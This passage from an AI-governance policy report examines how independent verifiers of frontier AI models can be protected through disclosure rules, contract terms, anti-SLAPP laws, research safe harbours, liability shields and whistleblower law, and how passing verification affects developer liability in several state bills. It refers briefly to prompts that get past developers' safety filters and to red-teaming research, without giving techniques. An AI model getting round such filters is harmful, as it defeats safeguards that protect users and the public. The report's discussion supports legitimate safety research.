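Secrecy can also make inspection reports less useful to companies choosing an auditor. Before 2002, audit firms reviewed one another and published an overall opinion on each firm's quality controls. Lennox and Pittman's *Auditing the Auditors* (2010) found that companies' choice of auditor responded to those opinions but not to the PCAOB's early reports, which omitted an overall opinion. Publication can also take years. The board inspected Deloitte in 2007, delivered its criticisms in May 2008 and published them in October 2011.

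An AI regulator should copy the PCAOB's deadline for fixing faults but make it much shorter, since a developer may replace the model within a year. It should also publish the criticism once the developer has fixed the fault, because under the PCAOB's rule a firm that repairs a serious fault every year can look the same to outsiders as one that never had any.

### Weighing disclosure against secrecy

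Software security offers some evidence on the effects of publishing a weakness. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. But an earlier study by Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that attacks on a vulnerability gradually increased after disclosure. Security researchers therefore usually warn the vendor before publishing and set a deadline, which is normally 90 days at Google's Project Zero.

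A verifier that finds prompts that get past a developer's filter could send them to the regulator and the developer at once. Within 30 days, it would tell the public that the filter had failed and how serious the failure was, and it could publish more about the method after a fix. Some details should stay private permanently, such as how to use a technique that works on models whose weights anyone can download, because no developer can repair every copy. Users still need to know that the technique exists.

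Findings about a developer's conduct rarely need such caution. An attacker learns little from reading that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, while customers and legislators learn a lot. Commercial secrets are harder to handle, as METR's November assessment shows. The developer has an interest in defining them broadly, so it should have to ask the regulator to approve each disputed cut and explain what harm publication would cause. If the regulator hasn't agreed by the deadline, the verifier should be free to publish.

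### Contract terms a verifier should refuse

Until the law settles these questions, the verifier's contract does. A small evaluator may fear losing the work if it objects alone, so evaluators would do better to refuse the same terms together:

- The developer must approve the report before publication. A week or two to correct facts and request redactions is enough.
- The developer may remove text without leaving a mark. The verifier should be able to show each cut, describe its general character and say whether a conclusion depends on it.
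- The developer may end the project without anyone disclosing that it began.
- The verifier must wait to publish until the developer has fixed the problem, with no final date.
- The verifier may not report a danger to regulators.
- The developer may quote or summarise the report, but the verifier may not correct it in public.
- The terms on scope, payment and redaction are confidential. Readers need them to judge how much a favourable report is worth.

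## Protecting verifiers and whistleblowers from lawsuits and retaliation

Even a verifier with good contract terms may face legal action from the developer after publishing an unwelcome finding. Legal fees of a few million dollars are a small expense for a frontier developer but could close a verifier with twenty staff, even if the verifier wins in court. Some other verifiers would soften their own findings in response.

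Each way of punishing a verifier calls for its own protection:

| What the developer can do | Protections that fit |
|---|---|
| Sue for defamation | Good-faith immunity, meaning protection from suits over honest work; a privilege for reports to officials |
| Sue for breach of contract or of the terms of service | Anti-SLAPP laws, which let courts throw out suits meant to silence critics at an early stage |
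| Claim computer misuse or copyright infringement | A research safe harbour, meaning a promise or law that stated conduct won't bring liability |
| Demand documents as part of some other lawsuit | Limits on what it can demand; payment of the verifier's costs |
| Dismiss the verifier before it reports | Notice to a regulator, with reasons |
| Refuse access next time | A safe harbour that covers accounts; a legal right of access; assignment by a regulator |

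### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported a rise in antisemitic and anti-Muslim posts after Elon Musk bought the platform. X's claims included breach of contract and computer misuse, according to Nayar, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supports the centre in court. X did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's order in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*, the centre accepted terms that banned scraping, the automated copying of data from a website, when it opened an account in 2019. X also objected that the centre had used another organisation's login to a service that analyses social media.

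Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the whole case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", as The Nightly's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out* reported. X wanted compensation for the advertising it lost when advertisers reacted to the reports, but Breyer held that it couldn't recover those losses by presenting a complaint about speech as a contract claim. The computer misuse claim failed because X hadn't described the kind of technical harm the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers.

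X appealed, arguing that Breyer had turned its ordinary contract claims into a defamation claim it never made (MLex, *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case*, 2024). MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers* reports that X considers the centre an activist group that manipulated the data to damage its business. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 30 September 2026 and has yet to rule, according to the Knight Institute, which filed briefs in both courts.

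X has a point that the centre accepted the terms, and a platform has legitimate reasons to control automated copying. But if X can recover money it lost because people believed a report, without showing the report was wrong, a developer could do the same to anyone who tests its public chatbot in a way the terms forbid. Embedded evaluators are probably more exposed than the centre was, because they sign detailed confidentiality agreements. If such an agreement fixes the damages for each breach in advance, the developer hardly has to discuss the report. Evaluators should ask for a cap on their liability and a clause excluding losses caused by people reading their findings.

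California's anti-SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation) law helped the centre a great deal. It requires a plaintiff who sues over speech on a public issue to show early on that the claim could succeed, and a plaintiff who can't must pay the defendant's legal fees. Until October 2025, defendants in federal courts in the Ninth Circuit could appeal immediately if a judge refused to strike a claim. *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal* (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Ninth Circuit has ended this right, so a verifier may have to pay for a full trial before an appeals court corrects a mistaken refusal. *Ninth Circuit Takes Sting Out of California Anti-SLAPP Law Again* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) concludes that defendants now have significantly stronger protection in California's state courts than in federal court.

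A developer can often choose where to sue. In November 2023 X sued the nonprofit Media Matters in Texas over reports about content on the platform. Federal courts there don't apply the state's anti-SLAPP law. By mid-2025 Media Matters had spent about $15 million on this and related legal fights, according to The New York Times. The United States has no federal anti-SLAPP law, but Congress could include a short one in an AI statute. It should cover anyone who publishes good-faith findings about a frontier model and provide for early dismissal, an immediate appeal and payment of legal fees. The European Union adopted an anti-SLAPP directive in 2024, though it covers only cases with a cross-border element.

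### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics

A developer can also impose legal costs without suing the verifier. In American litigation, each side can require outsiders to hand over relevant documents. OpenAI used this power in Elon Musk's lawsuit over its plans to restructure. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits received subpoenas after criticising OpenAI. The nonprofits considered the subpoenas far too broad.

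One of the subpoenas went to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small group that had criticised the restructuring and worked on SB 53, California's frontier AI law. In an account reprinted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin says a sheriff's deputy knocked on his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53. Tyler Johnston's Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, received a nearly identical subpoena that covered its communications with journalists.

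The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* summarises the company's explanation, given by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. He said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case and that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were funding or coordinating its critics. He also said that serving papers through a sheriff was standard, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had only suggested changes to fit it with other standards.

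This is a reasonable explanation for asking who funds Encode, but a weak one for demanding a lawyer's private messages about a state bill. Johnston said the Midas Project had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and would have told OpenAI so if asked.

In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*, the Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann explained that the nonprofits OpenAI had subpoenaed would face large legal bills whether they complied or fought. He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay. Lawyers soon told Johnston of the Midas Project that he didn't have to produce everything. But insurers refused to cover the group because of news reports about the subpoena, he said in *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. Being refused insurance could hurt a verifier more than the legal bill, since developers often won't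 give uninsured contractors access to their systems.

Federal court rules already require lawyers to avoid imposing an undue burden on anyone outside the case when they subpoena documents, and a judge can make the party that wants the documents pay for the search. But the recipient usually has to hire a lawyer to ask for this. A statute could require a developer that subpoenas a verifier to pay the reasonable costs in advance and show that it can't get the documents elsewhere. Interview notes need stronger protection because they could reveal which of the developer's employees spoke frankly.

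None of this would help with a government demand, such as the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of METR. A legal defence fund, funded by the levy that pays verifiers, could cover both kinds of demand.

### Defamation, trade secrets and reports to officials

Defamation suits are hard to win in the United States, where a well-known company normally has to prove that its critic knew a statement was false or seriously doubted its truth. But the suits can still last for years. In 1970, *Consumer Reports* reviewed a Bose loudspeaker and wrote that the sound of instruments tended to wander around the room. Bose sued, and the magazine's publisher finally won in the Supreme Court in 1984.

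Congress gave financial auditors a simpler defence in 1995, when it barred private lawsuits over the findings in one kind of report. An auditor may have to make this report to the SEC if it discovers a serious illegal act at a listed company and can't get the company to deal with it. The FRONTIER Act would similarly require licensed verifiers (IVOs) to warn the government of an imminent catastrophe, but it doesn't give them the same protection. Congress could add that protection in one sentence and extend it to IVOs' regular reports.

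Developers are more likely to sue verifiers over trade secrets than over defamation, because even a completely accurate report may reveal trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. This helps verifiers, but it doesn't cover publication or dangers that involve no suspected violation. An AI statute could extend the protection to confidential reports of serious danger and void any contract term that prevents such reports.

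### Safe harbours for outside researchers

Most people who test AI models have no special agreement with the developer, only the terms of service that every user accepts. Those terms often forbid what testers have to do, such as trying to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They reviewed seven developers' policies and found that researchers risked lawsuits and suspended accounts. Co-author Reid Southen, an artist, had lost his Midjourney accounts after showing that the image generator would reproduce scenes from films.

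"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer wouldn't sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it wouldn't suspend researchers' accounts for such work. Developers could let universities or other trusted bodies decide who qualified, or give suspended researchers an independent appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

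OpenAI had seen an early draft and extended its existing promise to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though it was unclear what either term covered. A year later, Longpre and colleagues' *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) called for safe harbours to cover every kind of safety flaw and proposed a shared system for reporting flaws that affect several developers' models.

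Developers' policies still protect conventional security research best. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to take legal action against researchers who find a security hole and follow the companies' disclosure rules. Research on the models' behaviour is less clearly protected. In 2024 Anthropic offered rewards for ways around its models' safeguards, but at first only to researchers it had invited. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other organisations, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that developers can adopt.

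Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring computer misuse charges over good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt AI safety research from the ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the main obstacles for researchers were terms of service and account suspensions, rather than copyright law. Researchers therefore depend on AI developers for most of their protection.

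A voluntary safe harbour is weak because the developer decides what counts as good faith and can change the policy at any time. Its disclosure rules may also forbid publication without the developer's consent. Brundage and colleagues recommend that both policymakers and developers create safe harbours for research and auditing, on condition that auditors follow established best practices. A statute could set the main conditions: researchers must use their own accounts, leave other people's data alone, warn the developer, and wait a fixed period before publishing details that would help an attacker. It should also protect researchers' accounts from suspension, since they can't do much without access to the model.

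### Dismissing a verifier before it reports

A developer that expects a bad report can try to dismiss the verifier before the report is signed. The July text of the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives requires a very large developer to retain an independent verification organization (IVO) but has no rule on dismissing one, so the developer could replace its IVO a week before a report was due. The new IVO would need months to learn the developer's systems, and the bill doesn't expressly require the old one to tell the government what it had found.

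Financial law treats an auditor's departure as a warning sign. An American listed company must announce it within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor. The auditor then writes a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's statements. EU law allows companies to dismiss an auditor only on proper grounds, and a difference of opinion about the accounts or the audit does not qualify.

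An AI statute could combine the two. The developer would give the regulator 30 days' notice of a dismissal, with reasons, and the IVO would keep its access during that time and submit its unfinished findings. The regulator could refuse the dismissal if the reasons were poor. The developer should be able to remove the IVO immediately if it leaks secrets or endangers security, but the IVO should still be able to send its findings to the regulator. These rules would place very little burden on a developer with a good reason to change verifiers.

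It is harder to protect verifiers from losing access to the next model when their work is voluntary. A law cannot easily force a company to renew an invitation, and the company can usually give a plausible reason for choosing someone else. Publicity would help somewhat. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish a report on each new model, including to what extent they used third parties to assess it. Congress could require the report to name any verifier that had examined the previous model and no longer had access, and to include both the verifier's and the developer's explanations.

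### The liability shield in the two House bills

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act were apparently more worried about lawsuits from disaster victims. Their earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), released in June, already protected IVOs from these. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes IVOs as immune from claims of loss from an AI model they have audited. The text is a little narrower and bars only claims connected with a catastrophic risk that has materialised, provided the IVO had a licence when it examined the model.

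Section 5 of the July bill keeps this shield, with one exception. If an IVO's wilful misconduct causes death or serious physical injury, the victims or their representatives may sue. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Roughly, the IVO must have intended to do something wrong, known that it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. Victims must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They can't demand the IVO's documents until it has had a chance to ask for dismissal and the judge has ruled on any such request. An IVO that followed the rules can't be held liable for wilful misconduct.

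The exception does not cover financial loss. Suppose an IVO knowingly certified a broken safeguard, and an attacker then used the model to destroy $2 billion of a company's data. The company could not sue the IVO. The government could revoke the IVO's licence and might prosecute it for lying to a federal agency, but neither would compensate the company.

The July text changes the June version in three ways:

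- The June draft had one licensed IVO check both whether a developer followed its safety framework and whether the framework was adequate, so the shield covered both jobs. The July bill gives the compliance audit to a third party that needs no licence and has no shield.
- The June draft required victims to set out every element of their claim in detail before seeing any of the IVO's documents. It even asked them to connect the misconduct to a "covered countermeasure administered to" the victim, a phrase evidently left over from the medical law. The July bill drops this requirement.
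- The June provisions on IVOs, including the shield, would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The July shield has no end date, which matters because a disaster could happen years after the assessment.

Neither version protects an IVO from the developer. If a developer sued over a critical report for defamation, breach of contract or disclosure of trade secrets, the claim normally wouldn't arise from a catastrophe, so the shield wouldn't apply. This gives an IVO another reason to be lenient, because the bill would protect it very strongly from lawsuits by people harmed by a model it approved, but not from lawsuits by a developer whose model it criticised.

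The shield also mentions only the IVO itself, while the law it borrows from explicitly protects employees and agents too. Victims might therefore try suing the person who signed the report. Subcontractors take on all the IVO's duties under the bill, but it is unclear whether they would share its immunity. Small specialist evaluators are likely to work as subcontractors, and one lawsuit could ruin them.

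### Whether immunity makes verifiers careless

The usual objection to shielding verifiers from lawsuits is that people take more care when they can be sued for carelessness. Financial auditing offers some evidence for this. In 1995 Congress made it harder for investors to sue over securities fraud and limited the share of damages an auditor would normally have to pay. Geiger and Raghunandan (2001) studied companies that went bankrupt and found that, after this change, auditors were less likely to have warned that the company might fail. Other things changed in the same years, so the law may not explain all of the difference.

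The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier to sue credit rating agencies. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) found that the agencies then gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, while their downgrades gave investors less information. The agencies seem to have protected themselves by becoming more pessimistic, not more accurate. An AI verifier that fears lawsuits could similarly call every model dangerous, which wouldn't help a regulator decide which one to stop.

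Too much liability can also make a verifier refuse the work. Dodd-Frank removed a rule that had protected rating agencies from being sued as experts over ratings quoted in official documents for investors. The agencies then refused to let issuers quote their ratings. The documents for some bonds legally had to include a rating, so sales of those bonds stalled until the SEC suspended the requirement days later.

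An IVO without any liability shield would probably also refuse. In a hypothetical case, if an IVO earned $3 million a year from a developer and faced a one in a thousand chance each year of being held liable for a $2 billion disaster, its average loss would be $2 million a year before legal fees. No small firm could pay such a judgment, and an insurer would struggle to price the risk. Some shield is therefore necessary, at least until insurers have more experience.

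Legal protection for verifiers doesn't have to cover gross negligence or fraud. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that an accounting firm was not liable to a lender for ordinary negligence, because a single mistake could otherwise expose it to unlimited claims from strangers. But the firm could still be liable for fraud, and the court added that very careless work could be evidence of fraud. Since a 2021 reform that followed the collapse of the payments company Wirecard, German law has capped the liability of a listed company's auditor at €16 million for ordinary negligence, with no cap for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.

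An AI law could use three levels:

1. For an honest mistake, the IVO would owe victims nothing, though it could still lose its licence.
2. For gross negligence, such as approving a safeguard it never tested or ignoring written warnings from its own staff, it would be liable up to a fixed cap. The law would require it to carry insurance for that amount.
3. For fraud, it would have no protection, and victims could recover financial losses as well as compensation for injury.

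The cap on an IVO's liability would have to be high enough that reaching it would hurt the IVO financially, and low enough for an insurer to cover. Perhaps $50 million would be suitable, with the coverage financed through the levy on developers. Insurers would then have a financial reason to check how an IVO works.

The law can protect verifiers more broadly from lawsuits by developers than from lawsuits by victims, because developers have other remedies for a verifier's honest mistake. They can correct errors before publication, respond to the report and challenge it before the regulator. A developer should be able to sue only if the verifier invented a finding or misused the developer's secrets.

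### Employees who report dangers

Employees often know about a danger before verifiers do, and they are easier for a developer to punish. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former employees from the promise. Such agreements can also leave verifiers with nobody willing to explain the developer's records.

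California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers. At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley and others proposed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored the House version. The Great American AI Act draft borrowed from several bipartisan bills, including some on whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

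| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | June 2026 draft | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | The same | Current and former workers, contractors and their staff, job applicants, shareholders, and people who help them |
| Which disclosures count | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law; failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal the technology | Breaches of federal law on AI | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act |
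| Who may receive them | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | The same | The employer, public authorities and, in some cases, the public |
| Main remedies | Court orders against retaliation; legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees | The same | Compensation; temporary court orders; the employer must prove it did not retaliate |

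Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, describes the June draft as similar in scope to the state laws, including their whistleblower protections, but the details differ. Suppose a safety engineer, a salesperson and an independent contractor each tell the attorney general that a model's biological weapons filter fails and that managers have decided to release the model anyway. SB 53 would protect only the engineer, although a general California law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law. The June draft would protect all three, but only if they reasonably believed that the developer was breaking federal law. It omits the AI Whistleblower Protection Act's wording about substantial dangers. Congress should restore that wording because few federal laws govern frontier models, so a dangerous decision may well be legal.

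The remedies in the June draft are fairly strong. A worker would first complain to the Labor Department and could take the case to a jury in federal court if the department had not decided it within 180 days. The developer could not use a contract to remove these rights or force the worker into private arbitration. SB 53 is weaker on compensation but requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Such a channel may help more often, since most people would rather see the problem fixed than sue their employer.

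The July text of the FRONTIER Act contains no whistleblower protection. It would create a confidential channel for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. But the Under Secretary would have to review only developers' reports, and an employee fired for using the channel would get no remedy from the bill. The bill would override state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its list of overridden laws doesn't mention retaliation, so SB 53's protections for employees would probably survive, though stating this explicitly in the bill would be safer.

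### Talking to a verifier, and working for one

None of the three American texts clearly protects an employee who talks to an outside verifier. They protect reports to officials and to people inside the company, and an IVO is neither, although an employee might argue that an embedded evaluator counts as someone working for the developer with authority to investigate. This is a serious gap because verifiers rely on interviews to discover what is missing from the records. A law that gives verifiers a right to question staff should also protect the staff who answer and those who approach a verifier on their own initiative.

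The June draft would partly protect a verifier's own staff. It covers any employer, so an IVO could not fire an analyst for telling a regulator that it had softened a report, at least if the analyst reasonably thought this broke federal law. But if the developer pressed the IVO to take the analyst off the project, the developer could argue that it had never employed or paid that person. A freelance evaluator paid directly by the developer would be better protected. SB 53's special protections cover only the developer's own employees.

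EU law is much better on this point. The whistleblower directive protects people who work for contractors and suppliers, which should include a verifier's staff. It also protects organisations they own or work for, and treats early cancellation of a contract as a possible form of retaliation. Someone who reports properly, and has reasonable grounds to think the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach, can use the report as a defence against claims of defamation, breach of copyright or disclosure of trade secrets. They may go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or immediately if the danger is imminent.

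The directive covers only breaches of EU law, and publishing a routine report does not make a verifier a whistleblower. But American legislators could copy its definition of who is protected almost word for word. If they also protected reports of serious dangers that break no law, an analyst at an IVO could report a failed filter to a regulator without first working out which statute the developer had violated.

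## Deciding whether verification should reduce a developer's liability

The FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers from most lawsuits by disaster victims, while some state bills would protect developers instead. These bills don't require developers to hire a verifier, but they give them a reason to. If a model passes verification and later injures someone, its developer has a better chance of winning the lawsuit. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes this as protection from some legal risk in exchange for meeting a heightened standard of care. Whether the public benefits depends largely on how much protection developers receive when their models pass.

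### One injury claim under four rules

A person who sues over an injury normally has to prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. The evidence only has to show that this is more likely than not.

Suppose a verifier passes a chatbot for the safety of its medical advice. After an update, the chatbot starts giving some parents the wrong doses for their children. Users complain, but for six weeks nobody at the developer reads the complaints. A child suffers permanent harm, and her family sues. The developer was careless, but it didn't know about the problem and hadn't lied to the verifier. A law could treat the pass in four ways:

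1. **Full immunity.** The developer shows that the chatbot had passed, and the judge dismisses the case. The family gets nothing and may never find out about the unread complaints.
2. **A defence the developer must prove.** The result depends on what the developer has to prove. If it only needs a valid certificate, the family loses, just as it would under full immunity. If the developer must also prove that it kept monitoring the chatbot properly, the unread complaints defeat the defence.
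3. **A presumption of reasonable care.** The court assumes that the developer was careful until the family produces evidence that it wasn't. The unread complaints are good evidence, so the family can probably still win, unless the law demands unusually strong proof.
4. **Admissible evidence.** The family has to prove carelessness in the usual way. The developer may tell the jury about the pass, and the jury may decide that it says little about complaints the developer ignored months later.

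### How California's offer shrank

An early version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, from March 2025, would have let AI developers use a certificate from a private body chosen by California's attorney general as a defence to any claim for injury or property damage, except one for intentional misconduct. The developer would have had to prove only that its model had a certificate at the time of the injury. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "near total immunity".

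The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The certifier might lose its right to issue certificates, but that wouldn't compensate anyone.

In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of due care that covered only developers. A victim could rebut the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found to contradict it, so the family in the chatbot example could probably do so easily. The bill still stalled that year. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded Fathom, the bill's sponsor, told Axios that the next version would offer a different type of legal protection.

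The presumption seems to have gone by June 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) summarises the bill in detail and lists no legal benefit for a developer that passes. The governor signed the final version on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The clause refers to having had an audit, not to passing one, so a victim could presumably use an unfavourable audit against the developer.

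### Ohio, Virginia and Connecticut

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, which Representative Ty Mathews introduced in December 2025, creates a presumption against liability for both developers and the businesses that deploy their models. The presumption applies only if the injury came from a risk that the verifier was licensed to check and did check. Passing a check on medical advice would therefore not help a developer whose chatbot leaked a patient's records.

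To overcome the Ohio presumption, a victim needs "clear and convincing" evidence that the defendant did at least one of six things:

- acted intentionally, wilfully or recklessly
- obtained the pass through serious misstatements or omissions
- broke a promise to the verifier
- failed to meet an express condition of the pass
- failed to tell the verifier about a new risk or a known weakness in its safeguards
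- failed to carry out a fix the verifier had prescribed

The victim must also prove that this conduct caused the injury.

Ordinary carelessness is not on the list, so the family in the chatbot example could easily lose. The developer didn't hide a known danger, because nobody had read the complaints. A developer could therefore benefit from knowing less about its own product. The family might win if the verifier had made reading complaints a condition of the pass, or if a court considered six weeks of neglect reckless. A lenient verifier would also be valuable to the developer because it could impose fewer conditions for the developer to break.

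The bill had committee hearings in March 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects it to affect very few lawsuits at first.

As introduced, the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) would have licensed verifiers without changing injury law or giving developers any protection in court. A later House version added immunity for the state and its officials but not for developers, and the legislature eventually ordered only a study. A developer in Virginia could still try to show a jury its certificate under the ordinary rules of evidence.

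Connecticut's evidence rule is part of a pilot programme that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. Under section 47 of HB 5222, now the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), a developer that passes verification may use the result as evidence in a private lawsuit over injury or property damage, but only for the risks that the verification covered. It can't use the result against the attorney general or a state agency. It also can't use the result if it acted recklessly, seriously misled the verifier or failed to carry out a required fix.

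That exception may be awkward to apply, because a judge would have to decide whether the developer was reckless before letting the jury hear that it passed verification, and recklessness may be what the parties dispute.

| Bill | What a pass does in an injury lawsuit | What the victim has to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, March 2025 | Gives a nearly complete defence | Prove intentional misconduct |
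| California SB 813, after the April 2025 amendments | Creates a presumption of due care | Produce admissible evidence against it |
| California SB 813, as signed | Counts as relevant evidence | Prove carelessness as usual |
| Ohio HB 628 | Creates a presumption against liability | Prove one of six kinds of misconduct, and that it caused the injury, by clear and convincing evidence |
| Virginia SB 384, as introduced | Nothing specified | Prove carelessness as usual |
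| Connecticut HB 5222 | Counts as evidence for the risks it covered | Prove carelessness as usual |

### The dispute over the bargain

Fathom argues that protection from lawsuits would give companies enough legal certainty to innovate with confidence. When Connecticut passed its pilot, Fathom called the evidence rule a meaningful incentive to take part. Gillian Hadfield praised the pilot for turning the idea of independent verification into "a working framework". Freedman concedes that verified products would still carry some risk, but says less than the industry standard.

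Lawsuits are also a poor way to control some dangers from AI. They come after the harm, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used an AI model. If a disaster costs more than the developer is worth, victims can't collect the full amount, so the threat of a lawsuit deters the developer less than it should. Reducing a developer's liability could be worthwhile if, in exchange, the developer accepted verification that prevented such harm.

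Fathom had its own stake in SB 813. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Fathom hoped to become one of the certifiers and believed that only a handful of organisations would qualify.

The committee mainly objected that immunity would remove a company's financial reason to keep looking for dangers once it had a certificate. A business using a certified model might avoid investigating problems so that nobody could later accuse it of causing harm intentionally. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies, pointed out that courts can already consider whether a defendant followed good safety standards. A developer can therefore cite a verifier's good standards in its defense, but a victim shouldn't lose the right to compensation because a verifier's standards were poor.

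A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute wanted the state simply to regulate AI developers, as it does makers of other dangerous products. This argument is convincing for the largest developers. Illinois already requires frontier developers to have an outside audit every year, so it doesn't need to weaken victims' rights to get those developers to agree to verification. Offering reduced liability in exchange for verification makes more sense for the many smaller AI companies that such laws don't cover.

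A voluntary scheme without much legal protection may not attract those companies either. The industry group TechNet complained that the January 2026 version of SB 813 lacked "clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Connecticut's pilot should provide some evidence, because its evaluation, due by the end of 2028, may examine how many companies took part.

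### Why a valuable pass attracts lenient verifiers

The California Senate Judiciary Committee also warned that certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards. The more a pass is worth in court, the stronger that reason becomes. Suppose a developer with a weak safeguard expects $60 million in injury claims over the next few years and would normally have to pay half of that. The percentages below are illustrative:

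| What a pass provides | Share of claims the developer pays | Expected cost of claims | Value of the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 50% | $30m | None |
| Admissible evidence | 40% | $24m | $6m |
| Ohio's presumption | 10% | $6m | $24m |
| Full immunity | 0% | $0 | $30m |

In the earlier model of verifiers' incentives, a false pass became profitable once the verifier expected more than $10 million in future fees from the client (0.5 × F > 0.1 × $50 million). A developer wouldn't pay that much for a pass worth $6 million in court, but it might for one worth $24 million or $30 million. It could keep hiring the verifier that passed it, without having to bribe anyone.

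Choosing a weak form of protection isn't enough by itself, because even admissible evidence would be worth $20 million to a developer that expected $200 million in claims. Random assignment would help much more, since it would cut the verifier's chance of losing the client after a bad report to 5%. The verifier would then profit from a false pass only if future fees exceeded $100 million.

Ohio's bill is meant to discourage leniency by requiring the attorney general to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it passed causes serious harm of the kind the verifier was checking for, though the attorney general may let the verifier fix the problem first. This could work for common injuries but would do little about rare disasters.

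### The SAFETY Act

Congress made a similar bargain after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Companies that sold bomb scanners and other security products feared that one missed attack could bankrupt them. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, they can ask the Department of Homeland Security to review a product or service. If the department approves it, the seller's liability for a terrorist attack can't exceed the amount of insurance the department requires the seller to carry. A higher level of approval also creates a presumption that the seller has a defence against most claims. Victims can overcome that presumption only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in the seller's application.

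This protection is very strong, but three features make it safer than the first version of SB 813. A government department reviews the product, so the seller can't choose a lenient verifier. Under the basic level of approval, victims can still recover money from an insurance policy. The department also considers whether the seller would be likely to withhold the product without protection. Frontier developers would struggle to show that they would, since they already sell their models to hundreds of millions of people.

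The Department of Homeland Security has approved hundreds of products and services, so the protection attracts sellers. There is much less evidence about whether it has made anyone safer, and the courts have hardly tested it. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, MGM Resorts, which ran the hotel he fired from, argued that the Act protected it because its security contractor had the higher approval. MGM sued more than 1,000 victims to get a ruling, but settled for up to $800 million before a court ruled.

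### Ohio's cybersecurity law

In 2018 Ohio gave businesses a defence against some lawsuits over stolen data. To use it, a business must prove that it followed a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The defence covers claims of carelessness but not breach of contract.

Ohio's cybersecurity law doesn't require a certificate, so a business has to defend its actual conduct in court and gains nothing merely by finding a lenient verifier. This approach would be harder to use for frontier AI, which has no equally mature framework for a court to apply.

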